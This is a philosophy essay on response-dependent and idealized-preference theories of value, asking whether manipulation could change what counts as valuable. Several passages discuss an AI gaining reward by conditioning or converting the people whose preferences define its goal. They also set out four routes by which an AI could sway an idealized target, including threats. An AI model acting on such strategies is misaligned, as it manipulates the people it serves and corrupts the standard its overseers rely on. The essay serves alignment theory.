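# Response-dependent and idealized-preference accounts of value, and whether they can be manipulated

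## How value can be defined by human responses

On a response-dependent account of value, a thing has value because specified people would respond to it in a specified way under specified conditions. Colour is the usual model. On one familiar view, a tomato is red because it would look red to ordinary observers in ordinary light, and some philosophers think goodness works in much the same way. According to Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. The idea is older. In *Response-Dependence* (2008), a survey of the field, Yates connects it with John Locke's view of colours, tastes and smells as powers to produce experiences in us.

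If value depends on how people would respond, changing people may also change what is valuable. Many of these theories therefore count the responses people would have after an idealization, a hypothetical improvement such as full information or better reasoning, rather than the responses they have now. Some proposals for advanced AI likewise make the idealized wishes of human beings the system's goal. Such an AI might be able to persuade or condition the people whose wishes are to be idealized. Whether the idealization protects the goal from that influence depends on how the idealization is defined.

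### The schema and its parts

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, sets out the general form for wrongness: an action is wrong if any being of a certain sort, considering it under certain conditions, would disapprove of it. The version for value runs:

> x is valuable if and only if people B, under conditions C, would respond to x in manner R.

According to Vallentyne, such accounts are appealing because they combine features of subjectivism and objectivism. Their defenders agree with subjectivists that value is grounded in the concerns and attitudes of beings with minds, so they don't need mysterious properties that impose requirements from outside. They also accept the objectivist view that people can be wrong about value, since only responses under conditions C count. A person who loathes a medicine because she thinks it is poison does not meet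 those conditions, and a whole society can fail to meet them too. Yates adds that the view could explain both where moral value comes from and how people know about it. If R is a desire, the view also explains why judging something good is connected with motivation.

The standard objection to defining value by human responses is that human psychology could have been different. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, asks whether morality would then require kicking dogs in some possible world, and whether an alien species with other feelings would have a morality true for it and not for us. He concludes that feelings and desires should not settle moral truth at all. Deliberate influence raises a similar worry in the actual world, because one person can change another's responses.

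How serious the worry is depends on what goes into the schema. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), Lewis proposes that values are all and only the things that we would be disposed to value if conditions were ideal. He notes that this leaves open what attitude valuing is, which category of things it applies to, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what modal status the equivalence has. The question of modal status includes the choice between a rigid account, which fixes whose responses count for every case, and a non-rigid one, which lets whose responses count vary with the case.

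Without some limit on B, the schema fits every property. Vallentyne shows this with squareness, which hardly anyone thinks depends on us. We can imagine beings who, under conditions C, see as square all and only the square things. A thing is then square if and only if these beings would see it as square under C, and the same construction works for any property. One remedy he suggests is to admit only beings, or only humans, who actually exist. But this ties value to people whom an influencer can reach. An influencer can't reach wholly invented judges, but a defender who relies on them has to explain why their responses make things valuable, when they might merely detect value that was already there.

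The members of B may also disagree. Vallentyne's schema depends on how *any* member would respond, so if some approve of a form of affirmative action and others disapprove, the policy is neither permissible nor impermissible. He accepts this middle category as long as it stays small. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* warns that with wider disagreement, either nothing is a value, because nothing draws the response from everybody, or there are only values-for-me and values-for-you. The rule for handling disagreement also determines how much influence it takes to change the verdict. If unanimity is required, changing one person's response is enough to stop something from being a value, while making something new a value requires winning over everyone who lacks the response.

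Conditions C cannot be defined as whatever conditions make people respond correctly. Yates gives a parallel for shape: a thing is square if and only if, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, it would look square to subjects who can judge shape accurately. This is true, but it leaves open whether squareness has anything to do with looks. Philosophers who follow Crispin Wright therefore require a substantial description of C that does not presuppose which responses are correct. For the same reason, adding "and nobody has manipulated them" to rule out manipulation is informative only if one can say what manipulation is without first saying which responses are correct.

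The response R could be approving of a thing, desiring it or judging it good. Yates points out that choosing the judgement puts "good" back into its own definition, so the account no longer reduces value to anything else. Koons argues that no single emotion corresponds to wrongness, because a cruel act can fittingly make one person angry and another sad, and anger is also a fitting reaction to mere incompetence. He finds accounts built on beliefs or judgements less worrying, because a judgement is easier to criticize as irrational than a feeling is. The choice of R also matters when responses can be influenced, since conditioning might make someone crave a thing without making her think it is good.

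### What makes a claim true, what supports it, and what an AI maximizes

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Either way, the gods love all and only the pious acts. The "if and only if" in the schema likewise leaves open which side explains the other. Yates explains that when ordinary people judge shapes under good conditions, their judgements reflect a fact that was already settled, whereas their judgements of colour can be thought of as settling the fact. A response-dependent account treats value like colour, so that responses settle what is valuable. Koons stresses that this is a stronger claim than that the right acts and the favoured responses always go together.

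What makes a value claim true is a separate question from how people find out that it is true. Wright treats the first question as metaphysical and the second as epistemological, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. A person who thinks that value is wholly independent of us may still consult calm and well-informed people, much as she would consult a thermometer. If someone manipulates those people, she loses some evidence, but the value does not change. On a response-dependent account, the same manipulation might change the value itself.

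Designers also build an AI to maximize a particular quantity. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes a common procedure in which engineers use a human's demonstrated preferences to build a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outputs, and then adjust the model until its outputs score highly. The paper criticizes research on aligning AI with human values for rarely trying to define values. A model can score highly under this procedure even if the reward function misrepresents what is valuable, or even what the person wants.

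*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but denies that they are its final standard. *Position* (2026), a paper about aligning AI with people's aspirations, supports ranking outcomes by idealized preferences rather than by the preferences people reveal in their behaviour. A designer can do this without accepting any response-dependent theory of value. She might choose idealized preferences as an AI's goal because she thinks they are good evidence of value that doesn't depend on human responses, or because she expects people to disagree less about them than about the alternatives. Conversely, a convinced response-dependent theorist might find idealized preferences too hard to compute and train a system on clicks instead.

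### Music and the screen

Suppose that a person rates an hour of practising music at 6 and an hour of watching a screen at 2. Someone then conditions her, pairing the screen with small rewards and the practice with small annoyances, until she rates music at 1 and the screen at 10. If the later ratings count, the conditioning has gained 4: the best hour open to her used to be worth 6 and is now worth 10. If the earlier ratings count, it has gained nothing. An hour of music still scores 6, and if she now spends the hour at the screen, as one would expect, it scores 2. (The gain of 4 assumes that both sets of ratings lie on one scale, which is open to doubt.)

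*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a case with the same structure. An AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once converted he rates it at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's ratings at that step, the best policy over more than two steps is to convert him and keep exposing him to the theories, even though he initially did not want this.

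Returning to the earlier ratings means an AI gets no credit for changing them, but Carroll and colleagues show that it may still have a reason to influence the person. They describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would hate being a poet once he became one. The assistant should still push him into poetry according to his original ratings, even though this would change his preferences.

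A working definition of manipulation is influence on beliefs or desires that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning, and the conditioning of the music student fits it. The exact definition is disputed, and *An Elusive Concept* (2025) raises the suspicion that there may not be one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats behavioural conditioning as a clear case of bypassing reason if it works as well as people imagine, but warns that people wildly exaggerate its power. The student's neat reversal from 6 and 2 to 1 and 10 is therefore a simplification.

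Influence can change the ratings without being manipulative. A good teacher of film might also have raised her rating of the screen by showing her things she had missed. If the target follows the later ratings, the teacher and the conditioner get the same credit. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that if AI alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems that obtain compliance by shaping what people want.

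Idealization is meant to do better, and how much better depends on what the conditioning changed. One form of idealization gives full information to the student as she is after the conditioning. If the conditioning made her falsely believe that practising damages her hearing and that watching the screen improves her memory, full information removes both beliefs. Her ratings then return to 6 and 2, provided nothing else had changed them.

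In another version, she has no false beliefs, but the conditioning has changed a basic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake. She may still rate the screen at 10 after learning every fact about music, screens and the conditioning itself. Learning where a desire came from sometimes weakens it, but full information doesn't guarantee that it will.

| Ratings that count | Gain from planting a false belief | Gain from changing a basic desire |
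|---|---|---|
| Later ratings as they stand | 4 | 4 |
| Later ratings after full information | none | 4, if the desire survives |
| Earlier ratings | none | none |

So full information cancels the gain from deceiving her but may leave the gain from changing what she wants. Deception can also change what she wants over time. If she watches for years because of a false belief, she may develop a taste for watching that outlasts the belief. Full information in the first week would have undone the whole effect, but five years later it would correct the belief and leave the taste.

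### Four routes for influence

A hypothetical blocks an AI's influence when nothing the AI does can change the target's verdict. An AI could influence an idealized target in four ways.

1. The starting psychology. Every idealization of an actual person begins from her beliefs, desires and dispositions at a particular time. The student's new basic desire enters the calculation here, and the idealization then carries it along with everything else she brings. Setting the starting point at a date before the AI could act would block this route. It would also hold her to what she wanted on that date, including whatever she would later have had good reason to give up.

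2. The choice and order of the idealizing steps. Somebody has to decide which improvements to include, and the result may be path dependent, meaning that it varies with the order or manner of the steps. Suppose that the idealization gives the student, with her original ratings intact, a long acquaintance with both pastimes. A year of the screen first might leave her too restless to take in the music, and a year of music first might leave her bored by the screen. An AI that arranged the steps, or talked the designers into one arrangement, could then choose the verdict without touching her actual desires.

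3. The evidence from which an AI estimates the target. Nobody can observe what a hypothetical person would want, and *Position* notes that the output of such an extrapolation, unlike accuracy or competence, has no external check today. An AI has to work from what actual people say and do. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reports that methods which ask people to describe their values in free text often collect polarized slogans instead, and warns that third parties can exploit this. The target may stay exactly where it was while the estimate of it moves. An AI that aims at the student's earlier ratings, but has records only of her hours at the screen after the conditioning, will probably conclude that she never cared much for music. Screening off the target does not prevent this mistake.

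4. The hypothetical person's own reasoning about the influencer. A fully informed student knows about the AI, and may know that it will act on her answer. Suppose that it has threatened to make life miserable for musicians unless her answer favours the screen. Her idealized self, with her original desires and no false beliefs, might then favour the screen out of prudence. The AI has planted no desire in anyone; it has changed a fact, and she has reasoned sensibly from it. One could ask her only what she values for its own sake, leaving aside what it would be safest to answer, but a frightened person may not answer that question candidly either. Keeping her ignorant of the AI would block the threat, at the cost of the full information that was supposed to make her verdict worth having.

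## Lewis's dispositional theory of value

In 1989 the Aristotelian Society published a symposium on dispositional theories of value by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston. Such theories define value by what people are disposed to want, much as fragility is a disposition to break. Smith wrote in a note to his paper that the three had discussed the subject so much that they could not always tell who had come up with which idea, though they did not end up fully agreeing.

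Lewis holds that values are what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He classifies this theory as naturalistic because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. It is also subjective, since it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, and internalist, since it builds in a connection between value and motivation.

### The five answers

The definition leaves five questions open, and the first is what valuing is. Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis takes valuing a thing to be desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't desires the cigarette without valuing it. The conditioned music student might be in the same position. If she craves the screen but hates the craving, she does not value the screen in Lewis's sense, so the conditioning has not yet changed what she values. It would have to make her want to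 want the screen, which may not take long, since people often come to endorse their habits.

Because Lewis takes valuing to be a kind of desiring, people can value only what they can desire. He thought that every desire could be understood as a desire about oneself, or *de se*. Wanting the world to be at peace, for instance, is wanting to live in a peaceful world. Nolan describes two 1991 letters to the philosopher Philip Pettit in which Lewis distinguishes trying to have a good quality oneself from trying to make it widespread. Lewis's theory allows for both kinds of valuing. If you and I both value courage in the first way, we have different aims, because I try to be courageous myself and you try to be courageous yourself, but if we both want courage to be common, we have the same aim.

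The ideal condition is imaginative acquaintance, which roughly means that the person imagines the thing fully and vividly. This requires her to grasp what she is responding to, but it doesn't require her to be kind. Someone with a taste for cruelty might like cruelty even more after imagining it in detail. Imaginative acquaintance also doesn't obviously undo conditioning, since a student who has learned to enjoy the screen would presumably enjoy it in imagination too.

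Nolan says that who "we" are may depend on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. In the limiting case, a person who talks about what is valuable speaks only for himself. This flexibility gives the theory some protection against manipulation. If an influencer converts half of a population, the other half can still speak truly about what is valuable, provided that "we" now covers only them. But they would lose the common standard by which they might have called the converts mistaken.

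Lewis holds that the equivalence between being a value and being something we are disposed to value is true by definition, without exception. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes his argument. Lewis claims that when we investigate values, we ignore the possibility that they differ from what we are disposed to value, and that we do so, on his theory, because "no such possibility exists." Svavarsdóttir doubts that we ignore it, since a person can care about having very clean and neat surroundings and still doubt that this has great value. Lewis had anticipated such doubts and asked for a detailed story in which some specific thing is a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse. Svavarsdóttir thinks theology can supply the detail. She concludes that Lewis has not successfully defended his theory as an analysis of the ordinary concept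 of value, though someone could still propose it as a reform of that concept.

### Would cruelty become good if we approved of it?

If values are necessarily what we are disposed to value, a change in our dispositions would seem to change what is valuable. Lewis asks whether his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, and he answers, "Not quite – but it comes too close for comfort."

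Vallentyne calls the same difficulty for wrongness the problem of "depraved reactions". He begins with an account on which an action is wrong if the members of the agent's society, at the time and in the world of the action, would disapprove of it. Human reactions might have been different because of, for example, evolutionary mutations or something in the atmosphere that affects character. If the people in such a world approve of torture for fun, the account makes it permissible there. Vallentyne thinks this is crazy. We want to call those people depraved and disregard their responses.

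He does think such an account is useful for judging how an agent acted from the agent's own perspective. He also notes that idealization reduces the problem, since the account could appeal to how the society's members would respond if they were fully informed, rational and benevolent. But if the idealization is only partial, the verdict still depends on some of their actual dispositions. Those dispositions vary between societies, so the account is still non-rigid, and a change in them that the idealization does not correct will change the verdict.

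The best-known rigid account is the ideal observer theory, which judges every action by the reactions of one specified kind of ideal being. Another is what Vallentyne calls a speaker-indexed account, on which the truth of a claim that an action is wrong depends on how the speaker's own society would respond, at the time and in the world in which she speaks. If we say that torture for fun is wrong in the depraved world, our society's disapproval makes the claim true, even if the people in that world approve of it.

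Vallentyne argues that a rigid account is really a form of objectivism, the view that moral properties do not consist in anybody's responses. Suppose that the chosen judges disapprove of exactly those actions that fail to maximize happiness. His argument then runs as follows:

1. The account fixes the judges, their dispositions and the conditions for all cases.
2. The judges' disapproval responds to features of the actions. If several features are each enough to provoke it, we can join them with "or" and treat the result as a single attribute. In the example, the attribute is failing to maximize happiness.
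3. Because the dispositions are fixed, an action in any possible world or time is wrong exactly when it has this attribute.
4. Attributes that necessarily occur in the same cases are identical.
5. Wrongness is therefore identical with failing to maximize happiness, and that attribute does not involve anyone's disapproval.

He compares this with the word "water". We might explain the word by pointing to the clear liquid we drink and find in rivers, but what we pick out is a chemical structure, H2O. Something with that structure would still be water in a world where people drank a different liquid. On a rigid account, we likewise use our disapproval to pick out an attribute that actions can have whether or not anybody disapproves, so the meaning of the word "wrong" is response-dependent but wrongness itself is not.

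Steps 2 and 4 depend on a broad notion of an attribute, as Vallentyne acknowledges. Some philosophers would deny that having either a mass of exactly 2 kilograms or a velocity of exactly 20 kilometres per hour is a single natural attribute. Others think attributes have parts in a certain order, so that being green and heavy is a different attribute from being heavy and green, even though exactly the same things have each. Step 4 fails on that second view, which Vallentyne sets aside because he is interested in attributes of actions apart from how anyone thinks of them.

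Spencer Smith (2024), in *On the Metaphysics of Relation-Response Properties*, gives a reason to resist step 4. His main example is blameworthiness. The word appears to name a relation to a response, that of being worthy of blame. Yet many philosophers use it for a property such as having acted wrongly from ill will. Spencer Smith thinks acting from ill will is better understood as a ground of blameworthiness, or what makes a person worthy of blame. He extends the point to words such as "desirable" and "admirable", and says theories should respect the structure of these words unless there is good reason not to.

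Spencer Smith applies this to an argument by Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who hold that a popular approach to such properties must deny that they have this relational structure. He finds the argument invalid as it stands, and adds that one natural repair relies on an account of when properties are identical that the argument's targets have good reason to reject. Vallentyne's step 4 is also a claim about when properties are identical. If we reject it, failing to maximize happiness may be what makes an action wrong without being identical to wrongness.

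I think Spencer Smith is right that the distinction between wrongness and its ground survives, but it does little to settle whether manipulation could change what is valuable, because on a rigid account the two occur in exactly the same actions whether or not they are identical.

 

A theory can also resist manipulation by defining value as what is worthy of a response. Koons points out that accounts on which an action *merits* a response do not threaten to make morality relative, because "merits" is itself normative. On such an account, conditioning people to desire cruelty does not make cruelty worthy of desire. Lewis can't use this defence without giving up his reduction, since he defines value by the responses we are disposed to have, not by whether the thing merits them.

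### Fixing the world, the date and the speaker

Rigidifying Lewis's definition, so that only the responses of people in the actual world count, seems to answer the question about cruelty. Cruelty would still be bad in a merely possible world where everybody approved of it. But an AI that changes people's responses changes them in the actual world, so the rigidified definition would count the changed responses.

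Suppose that in 2030 everyone would, under ideal conditions, value kindness and be repelled by cruelty. Over the next ten years, an AI changes people so that by 2040 everyone would value cruelty under the same conditions. Both sets of responses belong to the actual world, so defining value only by "actual responses" leaves open which set to use.

The account must therefore also specify the date of the responses that count. Suppose everyone condemns cruelty in 2030, but people have come to value it by 2040. Cruelty is bad in both years if the 2030 responses count, and good in both years if the 2040 responses count.

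A speaker-indexed account uses the date at which someone speaks. Suppose people come to approve of cruelty between 2030 and 2040. Someone who says in 2030 that "cruelty will still be bad in 2040" speaks truly, and so does someone who follows the same rule for using the word and says in 2040 that "cruelty is not bad". They do not contradict each other, because they use "bad" for different properties. Much the same could happen with "water" if another liquid replaced the water in the rivers and later speakers fixed the word's meaning by what they found there. We could accept that change in the use of "water". But the speaker in 2030 meant that people who approved of cruelty would be making a mistake, and in those people's sense of "bad" they are not making one.

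One could instead require all speakers, whenever they speak, to judge value by the responses of 2030. The speaker of 2040 would then be wrong about cruelty. But the choice of 2030 needs a justification. If the AI had begun its work in 2028, that date would be too late to avoid its influence. A much earlier date would hold people to outdated attitudes, and so would writing such a date into an AI's goal.

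| Whose responses count | Is cruelty in 2040 bad, in the 2030 speaker's sense? | In the 2040 speaker's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| People at the time of the act | No | No |
| People in the actual world, with no date | Undecided | Undecided |
| The speaker's society when she speaks | Yes | No |
| People in 2030, whoever speaks | Yes | Yes |

This difference affects what an influencer can gain. A planner gets no credit for converting people to cruelty if it keeps to the 2030 sense of "good", but it may get a great deal if it applies the word each year according to people's responses that year.

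Lewis's "not quite" fits this result. He can avoid saying that cruelty would have been good if we had been different, as long as our present dispositions fix what "good" means when we say it. This is still uncomfortable, because people with other dispositions could use the same rule and truly say the opposite.

Michael Smith thinks that rigidifying also leaves our concerns arbitrary. He starts from an example by the moral philosopher Philippa Foot, who observed that the citizens of Leningrad were not troubled during the siege by the thought that only their contingent devotion to the city kept the Germans out. Foot asks why people who care about justice should need more than such devotion. He replies that a citizen of Leningrad can accept that she loves her city because she grew up there, and that she would have loved Berlin if she had grown up there instead. She has no grounds for thinking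 that Berliners are mistaken to love Berlin.

We can ask whether justice deserves our concern, and we disapprove of people who care only for themselves. Michael Smith argues that if our concern for justice had no better explanation than upbringing, we could dislike such people but could not seriously think that they had gone wrong. He compares this dislike to his own dislike of people who constantly grin, which he would happily give up if someone gave him a way and a motive to do so.

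A defender of rigidifying might answer that my actual dislike of injustice extends to possible worlds in which I do not care about justice, so I also dislike what I would be there. Michael Smith suggested something similar in earlier work. He now replies that in one of those worlds I care only for myself, and there I dislike what I am here. Each version of me dislikes the other, and calling one of them "actual" gives no reason to prefer its attitude. The same holds for the people of 2030 and 2040. A rule that counts only the earlier responses protects those responses from the AI, but it does not show that they are better than the later ones.

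His own solution requires a justification for caring about justice that would appeal to any rational creature. He later developed this idea into a full rationalist theory. He admits that if no suitable principles of reason exist, judgements of rightness may all be false, unless we revise what we mean by "right". Lewis did not think an appeal to reason would help. In a passage Michael Smith quotes, Lewis considers the proposal to call the link "rational necessity" and count the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality, and he dismisses it as juggling with terms.

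Andy Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* offers a relativist alternative on which people with different dispositions need not talk past each other. His version is *de se*, like Lewis's account of desire. Roughly, to judge that kindness is a value is to take oneself to be disposed in a certain way towards kindness. A person in 2030 and a person in 2040 can then make or reject the same judgement, though it may be correct for one and incorrect for the other.

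This improves on the speaker-indexed account, where the two generations only seemed to disagree. But it does not protect against the AI. By changing people's dispositions, the AI changes which judgements about value are correct for them, and relativism provides no neutral position from which the earlier judgements are better.

### Dispositions that appear or vanish when tested

Even with the date and the speaker fixed, the theory depends on what it is to be disposed to value something. On a simple analysis, a person has this disposition if she would value the thing when placed in ideal conditions. In *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997), Lewis follows C.B. Martin in rejecting this kind of analysis for dispositions in general.

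Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish when put to the test. His best-known example is a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The sorcerer has done nothing to the glass, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it from breaking. Lewis argues that the glass is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck, because it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish. A tough glass might become fragile the moment someone strikes it, and then break.

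An AI could do what the sorcerer does. Suppose that the music student still has her original desires and, without interference, would come to value music after an hour of imagining it vividly. The AI has not yet influenced her, but if she begins the hour, it will quickly condition her to value the screen. On the simple analysis, she is disposed to value the screen and not music, although nothing about her has changed.

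Lewis's repair requires a causal basis in the thing itself. Something is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if it now has an intrinsic property, B, that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response if the thing received the stimulus and kept B for long enough. B must also supply everything that the thing's own properties contribute to the cause. The student's present musical temperament is such a property, because it would lead her to value music if she kept it through the hour. She is therefore disposed to value music even though the AI would never let her. She is not disposed to value the screen, because the AI would have to give her the basis for that response.

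The 1989 definition, which refers to what we "would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value", can be read in two ways. It could mean the dispositions the student would have once she was in ideal conditions, which the waiting AI would determine. It could also mean her present dispositions to respond to ideal conditions, which the AI's plan does not affect. A defender of Lewis who wants to exclude such interference should choose the second reading.

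It also excludes helpful interference. Lewis describes Willie, a weakling and pacifist who is dangerous to mess with only because his very big brother protects him. The disposition that makes Willie dangerous to mess with belongs to his brother. Similarly, if the student would come to value music only because a good teacher would step in whenever her attention wandered, she is not yet disposed to value it herself.

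The idealization has to allow some changes in a person and exclude others, so it requires a criterion for distinguishing improvement from tampering. We could exclude all tampering by asking what she would value if she entered ideal conditions and nothing intrinsic to her changed, but then she could not imagine anything new. Lewis rejects the corresponding proposal for glass because a struck glass that did not bend, compress or vibrate would not break.

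Lewis's repair does not help if the AI alters the student beforehand. Suppose it gives her a new intrinsic property that has no effect in ordinary life. She continues to practise, avoids the screen and sincerely says that she would rather play music. But if she imagined the screen vividly for an hour, the new property would make her desire to desire it. She now has a genuine disposition with a causal basis in herself. If she is speaking only for herself, the screen counts as a value under Lewis's definition, although none of her present desires has changed.

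The new property might also destroy her musical temperament as soon as she began to imagine music. Lewis accepts that one thing can have two opposite dispositions at once, so she would be finkishly disposed to value music and also disposed not to value it. His definition requires only that she have the disposition to value it. Music would therefore remain a value for her, alongside the screen, even though imagining it vividly would never lead her to value it. Counting her dispositions as they were before the alteration would remove the screen from her values, but her ordinary behaviour gives nobody a reason to suspect that they need to use an earlier date.

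## Ideal observers and fully rational agents

If changing people can change what is valuable, one remedy is to define value without referring to people's actual psychology. The philosopher Roderick Firth tried this by defining ethical words in terms of how an imaginary judge, the ideal observer, would react. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), appealed instead to desires that all fully rational agents would share.

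### Firth's observer

According to Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), to say that an act has some ethical property is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the observer's features in an online summary of the theory:

- omniscience about nonmoral facts
- omnipercipience, or the power to imagine every relevant experience vividly
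- disinterestedness, so that he has no stake in what happens to any particular person
- dispassionateness, so that he feels no jealousy, love or anger towards particular people
- consistency
- normalcy in all other respects

The omniscience covers only nonmoral facts, because an observer who already knew which acts were right would make the definition circular.

If these features settle how the observer reacts to everything, his reaction to an act depends only on them and on the facts about the act. The theory is then rigid and, by Vallentyne's argument, a form of objectivism. An influencer who brought everyone to approve of cruelty by 2040 would not change the observer's disapproval. People in 2030 and 2040 would also really contradict each other about cruelty, since both would be making claims about the same observer. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement*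 (2022) defends Firth's theory on similar grounds, arguing that absolute theories like this can explain how people and communities genuinely disagree.

An influencer can still change the facts of a case. Before her conditioning, the music student enjoyed practising, and an observer who favoured enjoyment would have approved of giving her an hour of practice. Afterwards she finds practice irritating and enjoys watching a screen, so he may prefer that she watch. If enjoyment is all he favours, he may even approve of the conditioning, although nobody has tampered with his standard. Whether he objects depends on what else he cares about, which the list of features does not specify.

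### What makes the observer react

Knowing every nonmoral fact and imagining every experience doesn't by itself make anyone care about anything. A being with no attachment to a victim or the torturer might vividly imagine the victim's pain and feel sympathy, pleasure or nothing. Richard Brandt made a related criticism in 1955, arguing that two observers could have the features Firth required and still react to the same act in opposite ways, because their past conditioning had given them different desires. An influencer can supply that kind of conditioning.

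Firth's requirement that the observer be otherwise normal makes the observer's reactions depend on actual human psychology again, although it might seem to fill the gap because other people's pain normally distresses human beings. If "normal" means usual among human beings, anyone who makes indifference to pain usual also makes the ideal observer indifferent. If it means usual in 1952, defenders of the account have to justify that date. If it means healthy, they have to identify the healthy reactions without first deciding which reactions are right.

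A defender of Firth can accept some disagreement among observers. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Thomas Carson's suggestion that if all ideal observers agree about only some moral questions, those questions have objectively correct answers and the others do not. No influencer could then change the agreed answers. The number of agreed answers depends on who counts as an ideal observer. If every conceivable being with the required knowledge and detachment counts, some will probably react strangely to anything, and few questions will have objectively correct answers. Admitting only observers with recognizably human feelings would widen the agreement but make it depend on those feelings.

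The difficulty, as Ben-Moshe describes it, is that if we judge by local standards we keep their biases, but if we set aside all local standards we have no basis for judging. He looks for a position between the two in Adam Smith's eighteenth-century account of the impartial spectator, a well-informed bystander with no connection to the parties. People construct this spectator in imagination from the experience of judging and being judged. At first he may share the prejudices of his society, so that a slaveholder learns to be fair only to other slaveholders. By finding out more about the slaves and imagining their lives, the slaveholder can come to extend the same fairness to everyone.

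Ben-Moshe illustrates the change with John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton denied the common story that African parents and children sold one another, and asked his readers to imagine what the captives went through.

On this account, the universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide but lets lesser standards vary. Adam Smith's example is a degree of politeness that was much admired in Russia but would have seemed barbarous at the French court. Someone could therefore change what counts as rude by changing a society's manners, but could not make slavery right by winning over the slaveholders. However, spreading the stories that Newton denied might keep slaveholders from discovering that slavery was wrong.

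The protection comes from counting everyone's interests equally. Ben-Moshe admits that his account assumes a prior association between morality and impartiality. He thinks this assumption is modest, because even slaveholders expect impartiality among themselves, and he does not assume at the outset that impartiality extends to all human beings. But he concedes that his explanation of how it comes to do so may not be true of every individual. Persuading a slaveholder who imagined his slaves' lives perfectly and still refused to count their interests would require a further argument. Pointing out that he has left people out is an argument only if leaving them out is a mistake.

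We could also make the observer benevolent. Vallentyne gives "fully rational and perfectly benevolent" as an example specification of the ideal beings, and Campbell (2018) is titled *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*. A benevolent observer would care about the victim whatever actual people had come to feel. But the theory was meant to explain value by the observer's reactions, and this version assumes from the start that people's wellbeing matters. Lillehammer (1999), in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, objects that if conditions are ideal because they lead people to favour the right ends, those ends must be right independently of anybody's response.

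The defender can answer the charge of circularity by describing benevolence as a psychological trait, the wish that others be happy, without using the words "right" or "good". This answer seems correct, but it doesn't explain why a benevolent observer should have more authority than a malicious one. The way benevolence is described also matters for manipulation, because if it means wanting people to get whatever they want, the observer will favour the screen once the student wants it.

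*Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason* (Lillehammer 2000) applies the objection to every ideal condition, including full information. Suppose ends are worth pursuing because people would favour them in condition C. We can ask why C has this authority when other conditions lack it. If C has it in its own right, at least one normative fact does not depend on responses. If C has it because people would favour C in a further condition, C*, the same question arises about C*. Letting C and C* be the same condition does not help, because people who doubt the authority of full information will not be reassured that fully informed people endorse it.

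Lillehammer concludes that realism, the view that some normative facts do not depend on responses, better explains the authority of ideal conditions. A response-dependent theorist could stop the regress by letting actual people decide which conditions count. But someone could then change the verdict by persuading those people to choose different conditions.

### Would rational agents agree?

Michael Smith hopes to derive the relevant reactions from rationality itself. As Lillehammer summarizes his view, you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do in your present circumstances if you were fully informed and had reached reflective equilibrium, a state in which your beliefs and desires fit together after mutual adjustment. The view also requires fully rational agents to converge on the same desires about what to do in those circumstances.

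Michael Smith's contribution to the 1989 symposium with Lewis describes how reason could produce such desires. Someone who wants an end and sees the means to it, but has no desire for the means, violates a principle of reason. Smith suggests that there may be a similar principle of limited altruism: if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, other things being equal. If this is a valid principle of reason, a person who sees the pain and has no desire to help is irrational as well as unkind.

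Convergence means that everyone would have the same desires about a given set of circumstances after becoming fully rational, whatever their starting psychology. Conditioning a person changes her starting psychology. Idealization protects her from this manipulation only if her old and new psychologies would lead to the same fully rational desires about those circumstances. Otherwise, the conditioning changes what her fully rational self would want.

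According to *The Moral Problem*, such reasons exist only if rational agents would converge. If they would not, there is no verdict for an influencer to control. A relativistic fallback that Michael Smith mentioned in 1989 would restore the verdicts and so make it possible to alter them.

In *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999), David Sobel doubted that there was good reason to expect agents who begin with different desires to end up with the same ones. In Lillehammer's extreme example, if reflective equilibrium has to build on a person's original beliefs and desires, someone with sufficiently twisted ones might end up favouring a universal holocaust. If the process may replace all of them, sufficiently bizarre and corrupting experiences might lead him to favour it too. Someone trying to influence the outcome would need to control the person's original beliefs and desires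 in the first case, and his experiences during the process in the second.

In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith replies that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that ignorance, self-interest or other distorting influences can often explain the disagreements that remain. This is some evidence for convergence, though the people who came to agree already had much in common. The evidence would also be much weaker if one very persuasive party had taken part in all the arguments.

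A stronger reply is in Michael Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*. He now tries to derive some shared desires from the idea of an agent:

1. An agent is a being that can find out what the world is like and act to satisfy its desires.
2. An ideal agent has these capacities to the fullest possible degree and has them robustly, so that slightly different circumstances would not destroy them.
3. Her capacities would not be robust if she merely happened not to want, at an earlier time, to deceive or obstruct her later self.
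4. They would also not be robust if other agents merely happened not to want to deceive or obstruct her, or merely happened to want to help her develop them.
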